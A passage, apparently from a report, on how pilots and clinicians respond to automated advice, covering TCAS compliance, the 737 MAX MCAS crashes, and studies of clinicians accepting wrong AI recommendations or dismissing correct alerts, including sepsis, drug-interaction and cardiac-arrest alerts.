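Even by the more generous method, only about a third of pilots correctly followed instructions to climb or descend, the advisories that require the biggest change. Pilots' responses affected how far apart the aircraft passed, although there were very few cases. After instructions to descend, the average vertical distance was 407 feet in the four cases where Method A counted the pilot as following the instruction, and 60 feet in the two where it counted the pilot as doing the opposite.

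The radar data cannot show why pilots made their decisions. RASG-PA lists pilots' stated reasons, including closeness to the ground, a suspected malfunction, misreading the advisory, and preferring the controller's instruction or their own judgement. False alarms probably contribute. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) attributes much of the problem to a mismatch between how real pilots behave and the TCAS designers' assumption that pilots would respond promptly and exactly. It also links undesirable responses to a high false alarm rate. In the European data, 65% of advisories were instructions to level off. TCAS typically issues these when two aircraft are approaching each other quickly but have clearances that would keep them 1,000 feet apart. A pilot who knows this may see little reason to hurry.

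*Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) found that pilots complied fully with the collision-avoidance system's instructions in 68% of test runs. Having the aircraft fly the manoeuvre automatically raised full compliance, but compliance fell sharply for one type of advisory, the crossing climb, in which an aircraft climbs through the other's altitude. A training programme was effective, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference.

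Pilots have a legal duty, a five-second standard and recurrent training, but roughly half of them fall short of the standard. A hospital that writes a clear rule should therefore expect staff to break it often, and should measure how often they do.

### The 737 MAX, where pilots had to stop the automation

The 737 MAX had software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. Boeing originally let MCAS act on a reading from either of two sensors, so one faulty sensor could set it off, as happened on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 189 and 157 people.

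Pilots could override MCAS in two ways. The natural way was to press the trim switches on the control wheel, which adjust the tail surface that MCAS was moving. This stopped or reversed the movement, but if the faulty reading continued, MCAS acted again five seconds later. The other way was to flip two cutout switches, which disconnected the electric motor that moved the tail surface. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how the Lion Air crew countered MCAS with the trim switches more than 20 times in six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few movements.

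Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem and take "immediate action". The NTSB report does not define "immediate" in seconds. According to a US House of Representatives committee's 2020 report on the aircraft, federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, but a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had needed more than ten.

The NTSB criticised how Boeing had tested its assumption. In the simulator, Boeing moved the tail surface as MCAS would but did not simulate the sensor failure behind it, so test pilots faced only one problem. In the accidents, the failed sensor also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how simultaneous alerts would affect pilots' responses. It recommended that manufacturers assess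 the full set of alerts, and that the US aviation regulator develop standards for systems that show crews which action to take first.

Another Lion Air crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft one flight earlier and landed safely. The captain used the cutout switches, turned the system back on, saw the problem return and switched it off for good. The Ethiopian crew apparently used the switches too, but stopping MCAS did not reverse its earlier nose-down commands, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the controls. The recorded data indicate that about half a minute before impact the switches were no longer in the cutout position, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

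The same could happen with a closed-loop oxygen device. If a clinician corrects the flow and the device resumes its own setting moments later, the clinician has not overridden it. Switching the device off may leave the patient on the wrong flow. A stop procedure has to keep the device off and specify the first manual flow setting.

### What experiments found

Psychologists had studied how hard it is to catch a machine's mistakes long before the 737 MAX crashes. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flight task that included monitoring gauges. Some had a computer aid that alerted them to events and recommended responses, and others had only the gauges. The gauges were always accurate, while the aid was highly reliable but sometimes wrong.

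When the aid failed to announce an event, participants who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without an aid. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, participants followed the recommendation about 65% of the time. The participants were students with nothing at stake, and these rates cover only the occasions when the aid failed, so they do not measure its overall effect. They do show that people can have correct information in view and still not use it.

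*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Joachim Meyer, 2004) distinguishes between two responses to a warning system. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means assuming that all is well when it is silent. The two can call for different levels of trust. The Bayesian Health sepsis flag, for example, was usually wrong when it appeared, yet it missed only a minority of sepsis cases. Lowering its threshold would catch more cases and make silence more reassuring, but it would add false alarms and give staff more reason to ignore them. Telling staff to trust the system "appropriately" does not help them decide whether to act on an alert or whether to rely on silence, which is another reason to have a separate rule for missing alerts.

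How much the system does also matters. *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. As automation did more, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but people were less aware of the situation and performed worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. The analysis covered many kinds of task and gives no error rate that a hospital could apply to sepsis alerts.

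The boundary it identified is still useful because the sepsis flag in Adam Hart's case falls on one side and the fluid order on the other. The hospital could move its staff to the side where people cope worst with a wrong output by attaching an order to the flag, without changing the software.

### What a hospital can borrow

Four features of the aviation rules suit a hospital protocol:

- **A stated precedence.** The protocol should specify whether a sepsis order or a fluid restriction prevails, and everyone involved should have the same version. It should also require the person who overrides to tell whoever is still acting on the recommendation.
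- **A stated time.** TCAS designers worked back from the moment of collision. A hospital can work back from the point at which delay would harm the patient, allowing for the time that treatment takes to start, which will give different limits for different kinds of recommendation.
- **Named exceptions.** A short list, such as dialysis or heart failure for rapid fluids, lets a nurse object without first having to win an argument about the software.
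- **A simple way to stop the system.** Staff should be able to find it while other alarms are sounding, and training on automation failures should include those alarms.

The TCAS rule that pilots must obey first is much harder to transfer to clinical care, partly because collision advisories are far more reliable than most clinical alerts. Collision advisories are based on measured distances and reported altitudes. Most alerts from the Epic and Bayesian Health sepsis tools were wrong. TCAS also has nuisance alerts, and *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) reports that reducing them without losing safety has been a significant challenge. Many advisories concern aircraft that would have missed each other anyway. But obeying an unnecessary advisory usually requires only a small change of altitude, whereas giving fluids unnecessarily could put a dialysis patient into respiratory failure.

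Pilots also receive few advisories. The European data contain about one for every 7,000 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would see one about every ten years. The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Resolution advisories* (2025) notes, however, that reports in Switzerland have been more frequent since 2022. An intensive care nurse, by contrast, may see several false alerts in a shift and could not obey each one immediately.

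Patients vary more than aircraft do. Three named warnings and a general safety clause cover most of the reasons to disobey TCAS, but no list could cover every reason to withhold a drug or change a triage level. TCAS takes priority over the pilot's eyesight because it usually has better information about the other aircraft. At the bedside, the clinician often has better information than the system, as Hart's case suggests. For most clinical alerts, a relevant finding from examining the patient should take priority over the recommendation.

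Hospitals also have more trouble than aviation does in establishing whether the human or the automated system was right. Radar shows how far apart two aircraft passed, even if it cannot show what would have happened without the advisory. Clinicians may still disagree days later about whether a patient had sepsis, and a patient who recovers after treatment might have recovered without it. Since the evidence for putting an AI's recommendation above a clinician's judgment will usually be weaker, an obey-first rule makes most sense where delay is dangerous and the first step takes few resources and is easy to reverse. If an AI ECG reader flags a possible heart attack, a hospital could require staff to repeat the ECG and call a cardiologist at once, but let the cardiologist decide whether to open the artery.

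## How often clinicians accept wrong AI advice

Letting the bedside clinician overrule the software protects a patient only if the clinician notices when the software is wrong. Researchers have tested this mostly in simulations and on written cases or stored images, and the clinicians' failure rates range from 7% to 80%. Much of the variation comes from how obvious the error was and what each team counted.

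### Intensive care doctors and extreme doses

The test closest to critical care took place in a simulation suite at Imperial College London. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care physicians through a ward round of six patients with sepsis. Each patient was a mannequin with a working monitor, a paper chart and a handover note, and a researcher played the bedside nurse. The physician assessed the patient and chose doses of intravenous fluid and noradrenaline, a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure), for the next hour. After seeing the AI's doses on a screen, the physician rated their agreement, chose doses again, and said whether they would stop the AI's doses if they were about to be given automatically.

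The researchers had written the recommendations themselves. Each physician received six, of which four were safe and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses of one or both drugs. One unsafe recommendation was to give far more vasopressor to a patient who already had high blood pressure and whose heart valves were infected and leaking.

The study had 228 trials, 76 of them with unsafe advice. Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe advice rises to 92% if it includes physicians who asked for a senior opinion. The paper's abstract gives only this higher figure, as the share who "rejected" the advice. About 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead on the physician's own decision, about six of them without a request for help. Counting a request as a rejection assumes that the senior doctor would have stopped the dose.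 That is likely, but the senior physicians in the study stopped only 83% of unsafe recommendations themselves.

Physicians also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, or about 44, so roughly two in five of all the stops were of advice that the researchers had designed as safe. Some of these stops probably reflected reasonable disagreement, since the physicians' own starting doses varied widely and nobody knows the ideal dose in sepsis.

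Several features of the set-up made the unsafe advice easier to catch. The physicians were under no time pressure, with about seven minutes allowed per patient. They committed to their own doses before seeing the AI's, and they knew that nobody had yet tested the system prospectively. The unsafe doses were also extreme, which Festor and colleagues accept may have inflated the stopping rate. An infusion 30% too high is less obviously wrong than a huge one, so 83% is a poor guide to how often staff would catch a moderate error on a busy night.

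Junior physicians (less than five years in intensive care) asked for a second opinion in 70% of trials, and seniors in 28%. Unsafe advice prompted more requests, from 40% of trials before physicians saw any recommendation to 57% after they saw an unsafe one. On their own, juniors stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations and seniors 83%, a difference that could easily be chance. With requests for help included, the figures were 94% and 91%. The juniors' higher figure therefore depended on having someone to ask, and it would fall back towards 79% in a department where the only senior doctor is busy with a cardiac arrest.

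The study also tested pressure from a colleague. In one of the two unsafe scenarios, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind about stopping the AI. Physicians kept to their decision in 95% of cases, but two, both junior, gave way and let an unsafe dose go ahead. The pressure was mild and came from someone without authority over the physician, whereas Adam Hart's charge nurse in Nevada was running his shift.

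### Following part of the advice

A physician can refuse a recommendation and still move towards it. Festor and colleagues' physicians changed at least one dose in 46% of trials after they saw the AI's numbers. To measure this kind of influence, researchers use the weight of advice, which expresses how far a person moved as a share of the distance to the advice:

weight of advice = (final choice − initial choice) ÷ (advice − initial choice)

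Suppose a doctor plans to give noradrenaline at 0.10 micrograms per kilogram per minute, the AI recommends 0.30, and the doctor orders 0.16. The doctor has moved 0.06 of a possible 0.20, so the weight of advice is 0.3. A weight of 0 means the doctor kept the planned dose, 1 means the doctor adopted the AI's dose, and a negative value means the doctor moved away from the advice. The measure is undefined if the AI recommends exactly what the doctor had planned.

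The effect of a 0.3 weight on the patient depends on how wrong the advice is. If the AI had recommended 0.50, the same doctor giving it the same weight would have ordered 0.22, more than double the original plan. A record of accepted and rejected recommendations would list that order as an override.

Festor and colleagues found no significant difference in weight of advice between safe and unsafe recommendations, even though physicians stopped the unsafe ones far more often. Physicians changed their vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice, largely because the unsafe doses were much further from what they had planned. Somewhat reassuringly, the physicians most influenced by unsafe advice tended to be the ones who asked for a second opinion.

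*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites work suggesting that a sensible weight for advice is about 0.5 when the advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate. It also cites research in which people gave other people's advice a weight of about 0.3. General practitioners who estimated cancer risk with AI help gave the AI's advice a weight of 0.54. These benchmarks don't help when the advice is wrong, because any positive weight then makes the decision worse, unless the clinician's initial estimate was wrong in the other direction.

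### Pathologists and a ten-second countdown

Rosbach and colleagues ran the most direct test of time pressure, though in a laboratory specialty. They asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images with help from a working AI model, which was accurate on about half and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

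The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level that one type of DNA test requires. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), an expert who had been right alone ended up wrong with the help of an incorrect AI estimate.

| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, working alone (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error, with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
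| Correct judgements overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those overturned judgements | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Average reliance on the AI (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The 7% can't be compared directly with the 17% of unsafe doses that Festor's physicians let through, because the two figures have different denominators. Festor and colleagues divided by the number of times the advice was unsafe. Rosbach and colleagues divided by all assessments, including those in which the AI was right and those in which the expert had already been wrong. If the AI had been on the wrong side of the 25% threshold in a quarter of the assessments, the same 38 cases would be 27% of its errors. Anyone who quotes a rate of wrong acceptance in a protocol should check which denominator it uses.

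The AI reduced the experts' average error, but at the threshold it moved them from right to wrong more often (38 times) than from wrong to right (29 times). A hospital that validates a tool on average accuracy could miss this effect, which matters wherever a cut-off triggers treatment.

Some of the 38 may not have been caused by the AI. People who estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart, will sometimes give answers on different sides of a cutoff even without advice, and the study had no group that repeated the task unaided. A simulation of primary care, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, shows how often doctors can match an AI's errors without seeing them. Its AI suggested a wrong diagnosis in 51 of the 140 consultations where doctors could see its suggestions, and the doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of them (57%).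 In the comparison group, where the AI's suggestions were hidden, doctors still matched its wrong diagnoses in 19 of 47 consultations (40%). The difference was not statistically significant. People and software both tend to get hard cases wrong, so a count of wrong acceptances without an unaided comparison will overstate the AI's effect.

Rosbach and colleagues concluded that time pressure did not make clinicians accept wrong AI advice more often but did make the resulting errors more severe. The evidence for both conclusions is weak. The finding of no difference in frequency comes from a small number of cases. For severity, each average error in the overturned judgements comes from 19 cases that varied by about 20 points, and chance could produce an 8-point gap between two such groups.

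The rise in reliance has better support because it was statistically significant across all the experts, but it is modest. If the advice differed from an expert's own estimate by 40 points, a rise from 0.48 to 0.54 would shift the final answer by another 2.4 points. The reliance score is also a variant of weight of advice that ignores whether the expert moved towards the advice or away from it. If the doctor in the noradrenaline example had responded to the AI by cutting the dose to 0.06, the ordinary weight would be −0.2, but the score in this version would be 0.14, and the doctor would be classed as slightly reliant.

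Earlier studies disagree on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation. Rosbach and colleagues cite Rice and colleagues (2008), who found that it did, and Rieger and Manzey (2022), who found that people relied on automation less, and suggest that the effect depends on the task. One possible reason is that reading and using advice takes time. A hurried person will rely on the AI when accepting its answer is the quickest way to finish, but may skip advice that is one more thing to look at. If so, a single "accept" button on a pre-filled order would encourage people to rely on the AI under pressure, while an alert that opens three screens of detail would encourage them to ignore it. None of these experiments tested that idea on clinicians.

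A ten-second limit on a screen also differs from the time pressure clinicians usually face. Pathologists are usually short of time because they have many cases, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge, and emergency nurses because other patients need attention and people keep interrupting them. A protocol could reasonably assume that urgency makes people somewhat more likely to follow the AI, but the evidence does not support a specific figure for the increase.

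### What experience protects against

The most alarming figures come from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the scale radiologists use to grade how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

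| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. But the table compares wrong advice with right advice, so the drop combines the harm of a bad suggestion with the loss of a good one. Sánchez adds that the AI erred in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than such systems do in clinical use, and that nothing depended on the readings, so the experiment does not estimate what happens in routine screening.

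Radiologists may have done much worse than Festor's intensive care doctors partly because a somewhat wrong mammogram category is harder to spot than an extreme overdose. The intensive care doctors could also check the advice against the patient, monitor and chart, while a radiologist has little beyond the image itself. This difference is encouraging for bedside protocols, provided that staff go to the patient. It is less encouraging for AI that reads scans and ECGs at night, when the person checking the output may be a junior doctor with no other information.

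In other studies, too, experience reduced reliance on AI but did not eliminate it. In Rosbach and colleagues' data, reliance was 0.06 lower with each step up in experience, such as from 5–10 years to 10–15. Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the AI slightly less, but those who felt more confident while using it had followed it more. A clinician's assurance that they have checked the output is therefore poor evidence that they judged it independently.

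Junior staff also have the most to gain from AI, according to earlier research discussed in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of software that looks for collapsed lungs. But emergency medicine specialists in the study gained 42.6 points on subtle cases with AI assistance, from which the study infers that experience is not a "sufficient safeguard". If specialists need the software that much to find a subtle collapse, they are unlikely to notice when it misses one.

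Experiments on missed findings suggest this worry is justified. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI. Among cancers the AI failed to mark, the median share that readers found fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. These are omission errors. The study was small and its test set contained unusually many AI errors, but the result supports a separate rule for missing alerts.

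Clinicians may not readily learn from an AI system's mistakes as they use it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had physicians treat a series of fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as either highly or barely sensitive to a medicine. Feedback after each patient was enough to show that the two groups responded equally well, but the physicians struggled to learn this. Emergency doctors get less feedback, since many patients leave the department before anyone knows whether the AI's alert was right.

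### Whether explanations help

Many systems are designed to make errors visible by showing the reasons for a recommendation, such as the measurements that contributed most to a risk score or a coloured patch over the suspicious part of a scan. These explanations would allow a quick check if clinicians could spot a bad recommendation by its bad reasons.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised trial published in JAMA in 2023, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether the patients had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist reports that 226 of them saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. According to Patient Safety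 Learning's summary (2023), accuracy rose by 4.4% over the clinicians' baseline with a standard model and its explanations, and fell by 11.3% with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Explanations did not mitigate the harm from the biased model.

Bias of this kind is a hard test for clinicians because the model makes the same mistake for a whole class of patients, and each instance can look plausible on its own. The trial still undercuts a common assumption in regulation that being able to review the basis of a recommendation protects clinicians against relying on it too heavily. The FDA's fourth criterion for unregulated decision support reflects this assumption. Clinicians in this trial had a basis to review, but the wrong predictions still misled them.

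Eye-tracking data from Festor and colleagues, usable for 19 of the 38 physicians, suggest one reason. Physicians looked at the AI's screen more when its advice was unsafe (an average of 960 fixations, against 700 when it was safe), so they evidently noticed something odd. But they did not look more at any of the four kinds of explanation on the screen, which included the five patient measurements that had most influenced the recommendation and the predicted effect on mortality. They also did not go back to the chart, the monitor or the patient more often. Festor and colleagues interpret this as showing no visible wish to find out why the advice was wrong. A kinder interpretation is that the physicians had just examined the patient and chosen a dose, so they could already see that the AI's dose was far from it. Under either interpretation, the explanations did not cause physicians to reject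 the unsafe doses.

Results across the wider literature are mixed. Of the 53 studies in Strong and colleagues' review that dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty, 38 reported better interpretability and accuracy, while 22, including some of the same studies, found that the format mattered, with some formats adding mental effort or encouraging over-reliance. An experiment in another review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, separates the effect of the explanation from that of the AI. When 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans, the AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the image regions behind the prediction raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

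Sánchez gives a technical reason to doubt explanations. Most are approximations that a separate method computes after the model has made its prediction, and two methods can contradict each other about the same prediction. A persuasive explanation may therefore raise trust in wrong output as much as in right output. Reading it also takes time, which is a further drawback in an emergency. An explanation may still help a clinician notice that the software used an outdated blood pressure, but on the evidence so far, hospitals have no reason to count a clinician's review of the explanation as a safety check.

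### Wrong answers in fluent prose

Language models present their advice as a reasoned argument. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

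Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given wrong advice in three of six cases averaged 73.3%. The first group ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, and the second did so in 76.1%. The second group's averages understate the effect of wrong advice because they include the three cases with good advice. If that group did as well as the first on those three, and all six cases were equally hard, it ranked the right diagnosis first in only about 62% of the cases with wrong advice.

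Using the recommendations was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT. Neither haste nor ignorance of the risk explains the result, because the physicians had more than twelve minutes per case and had all taken a training course. Sánchez points out that the trial cannot show whether the course helped, since it had no untrained group. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, found that warning labels on individual answers and a note on the model's general accuracy together raised scores by 7.6 points.

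A trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, points to the opposite failure, in which clinicians do not benefit from good AI advice. Fifty physicians in internal, family and emergency medicine worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why the physicians gained so little from the model, so it is unclear whether they asked poor questions or dismissed good replies.

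### Little evidence from real emergencies

All the experiments above used mannequins, written cases, simulated consultations or stored images. The Imperial College simulation most closely resembled bedside care, but clinicians had no other patients competing for their attention and made only one decision about each patient. In real treatment, clinicians make a series of decisions, and a wrong dose changes the blood pressure that the AI uses for its next recommendation.

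Few studies in live emergency care have measured how often clinicians accept wrong AI advice. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in four comprehensive stroke centres, where software that detected blocked brain arteries and messaged the team allowed clot removal to start about 11 minutes earlier among 243 treated patients. The trial was designed to measure speed and does not show how often staff acted on wrong alerts. Of the 26 studies of treatment decisions in Strong and colleagues' review, only four defined effectiveness by patient outcomes in real care.

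Surveys of staff cannot establish how often clinicians accept wrong AI advice, because reported trust can be a bad predictor of behaviour. Strong and colleagues found that 41 of the 57 studies that measured trust in AI relied on self-reports. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study in which most participants were nurses, participants trusted the incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. The study contrasts this with research on 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice of any kind.

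Apart from that pilot, nearly all the participants in the experiments were physicians, and a researcher reading from a script played the only nurse in the Imperial College simulation. Yet in many hospitals a nurse is the first to see a sepsis alert or a triage score. The best available estimate of how often nurses accept wrong advice comes from short written cases in primary care.

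## How often clinicians reject correct AI warnings

Hospital software usually logs the alerts that staff dismiss, so much of the evidence on rejected warnings comes from real patients, whereas the evidence on accepting incorrect AI advice comes mainly from simulations. The logs only show how often staff dismissed alerts, so someone has to review the patient's chart to determine whether they were right.

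### Drug alerts

The longest record of how clinicians respond to warnings comes from prescribing software, which checks each order against fixed rules and displays a warning if, for example, the dose looks too high or the patient has a recorded allergy. These rules are much simpler than an AI model, but clinicians still have to accept or dismiss a warning while trying to do something else.

In 23 studies reviewed by Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*), prescribers overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Physicians at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug interaction warnings (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*). Prescribers observed on three English cardiology wards overrode 69% of 199 alerts (Bell, Garfield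 and colleagues, 2018, *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*).

A high override rate does not necessarily mean that clinicians are careless. In one study that Poly and colleagues include, emergency doctors overrode 94% of interaction alerts and doctors on general wards overrode 57%. Reviewers judged about 60% of the emergency overrides appropriate, compared with 40% on the wards. The emergency doctors may have overridden a larger share of alerts, and been right more often, because they saw different ones.

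The review also includes a study of six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, where staff overrode 88.5% of 24,231 drug alerts in 2016 and 2017. Two clinical pharmacists examined 2,448 of the overrides, from categories the researchers chose partly for their potential to cause harm, and judged 81.6% of them appropriate. Many of the alerts were plainly mistaken. Some warned of an allergy to acetaminophen (paracetamol) in patients whose recorded reaction was to a combination of acetaminophen and another drug. Others warned against giving two blood thinners together when the doctor was replacing one with the other.

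The pharmacists agreed with 87.5% of overrides of kidney-related alerts but only 43.9% of overrides of dose alerts, most of which concerned sedatives. "Will monitor" was the most common reason prescribers gave for overriding a dose alert, but fewer than half of these orders included an instruction to withhold the drug if, for example, the patient's blood pressure fell.

Among patients who went on to receive the drug, the researchers counted 16.5 adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. But 52 of the 56 events were only possibly due to the drug, and 36 were a lengthening of the QT interval on the ECG, which indicates a risk of dangerous heart rhythms. The pharmacists also considered the patient's earlier QT interval when judging an override, so a patient whose interval was already long was more likely both to have an "inappropriate" override and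 to have an "event". One such patient had a cardiac arrest after a prescriber overrode an alert, and died a few days later. The researchers classed the link to the drug as possible.

Making every override harder in response to the 88.5% figure would mostly obstruct good decisions. A hospital would do better to switch off the alerts that staff nearly always reject for good reason and look closely at the few types, such as sedative dose alerts, that staff are often wrong to reject.

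### An alert for cardiac arrest

A randomised trial in Copenhagen provides the clearest evidence of clinicians disregarding correct AI warnings in an emergency. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software that analyses the audio of emergency calls and estimates every second whether the patient is in cardiac arrest. About 70% of the dispatchers are nurses and the rest are paramedics. When they recognise an arrest, they can talk the caller through chest compressions before the ambulance arrives.

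Over 16 months the software processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 were cardiac arrests that began before any ambulance crew arrived. It recognized more of these arrests than the dispatchers did, but raised many more false alarms.

| | Dispatchers | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests recognised | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Other calls correctly classed as not an arrest | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Positive predictive value | 55.8% | 17.8% |

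In the trial, when the software detected a possible cardiac arrest, a prominent alert appeared on the dispatcher's screen in a randomly chosen half of calls. A dispatcher who accepted the alert was supposed to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician immediately. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 confirmed arrests (93.1%) with the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups.

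Both percentages are higher than the 77.5% in the table because the trial analysed only arrests that the software had detected, and these were probably easier to recognise. Blomberg and colleagues made the trial large enough to detect a gain of ten percentage points, which was impossible for dispatchers who already recognised 90.5% of arrests. A gain of two or three points would be worth having, but the trial was too small to confirm or exclude it.

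Dispatchers failed to recognise 22 cardiac arrests with a correct warning on the screen. The alert also did little to speed up recognition of the others. Dispatchers recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after the alert appeared, compared with 22 seconds after it would have appeared when the software hid it.

Several factors may explain this. More than four in five alerts were false. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes that the software did not explain its predictions, so a dispatcher mid-call had no quick way to tell a correct alert from a false one. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that dispatchers had not complied with the alerts, and wrote that in hindsight they should have given the dispatchers more training.

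If dispatchers had obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests across the two groups and sent 1,519 more full emergency responses, or about 28 for each extra arrest. The number of extra responses is lower than the 4,283 false alerts because dispatchers had already sent a full response to nearly two-thirds of those calls. Total emergency dispatches would have risen by 2.7%. A service with spare ambulances could reasonably accept that increase, because cardiac arrest needs an immediate response and a crew can turn back if the alert proves false. In a service already short of ambulances, the false alarms would delay help for other patients.

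The software was also unavailable for about a quarter of the centre's calls because its servers could not handle the load. A dispatcher who was reassured by the absence of an alert would sometimes have been relying on software that had not analysed the call.

### Two sepsis systems

Epic's first sepsis model, which hundreds of US hospitals used, gave staff good reason to be sceptical. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a 2021 evaluation of nearly 40,000 hospital stays. The model alerted on almost one in five patients, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Staff who responded only to the first alert for each patient would still have had to assess eight patients to find one with sepsis. Mirugwe (2026) writes in an opinion article, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, that the model also missed two-thirds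 of cases.

Epic's model gave a patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a patient without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Epic had reported 76% to 83%. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to how Epic had built the model. Epic trained it on billing codes and defined the onset of sepsis as the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model could therefore score well by detecting cases that clinicians already suspected. Epic told Scientific American that studies in clinical settings had found better outcomes with its model.

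Clinicians responded much more readily to TREWS, the Johns Hopkins system that asks them to confirm or dismiss each alert. In results published in 2022, they evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. The 38% counts cases that clinicians believed to be sepsis, while Epic's 12% comes from fixed criteria that the Michigan team applied to the records, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The gap is wide enough that TREWS alerts were probably more reliable, but the two studies do not show by how much.

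The TREWS researchers also compared outcomes by speed of response. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for how ill the patients were. This was a cohort study, because patients were not randomly assigned to a quick or slow response. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of 11 studies, lists it correctly, but Mirugwe calls it a trial.

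In the TREWS study, patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed quickly may have differed from the others to begin with. Sepsis is easy to confirm in someone with a fever and an obvious urinary infection. It takes longer to confirm in someone with cancer, heart failure and a normal temperature, who is also more likely to die with or without an alert. Staffing could produce the same pattern, since a team with time to answer an alert also has time to notice a falling blood pressure. Statistical adjustment removes only the differences that researchers have measured. Since TREWS had flagged every patient in the comparison, the study does not show how they would have fared without it.

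A randomised trial in Thailand, described in the same review, provides better evidence that a sepsis alert can change treatment. With an AI alert, 68% of emergency patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under standard care. The gain in speed was modest, and only three of the review's 11 studies went beyond diagnostic accuracy to examine what happened in real care.

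### Epic's second version

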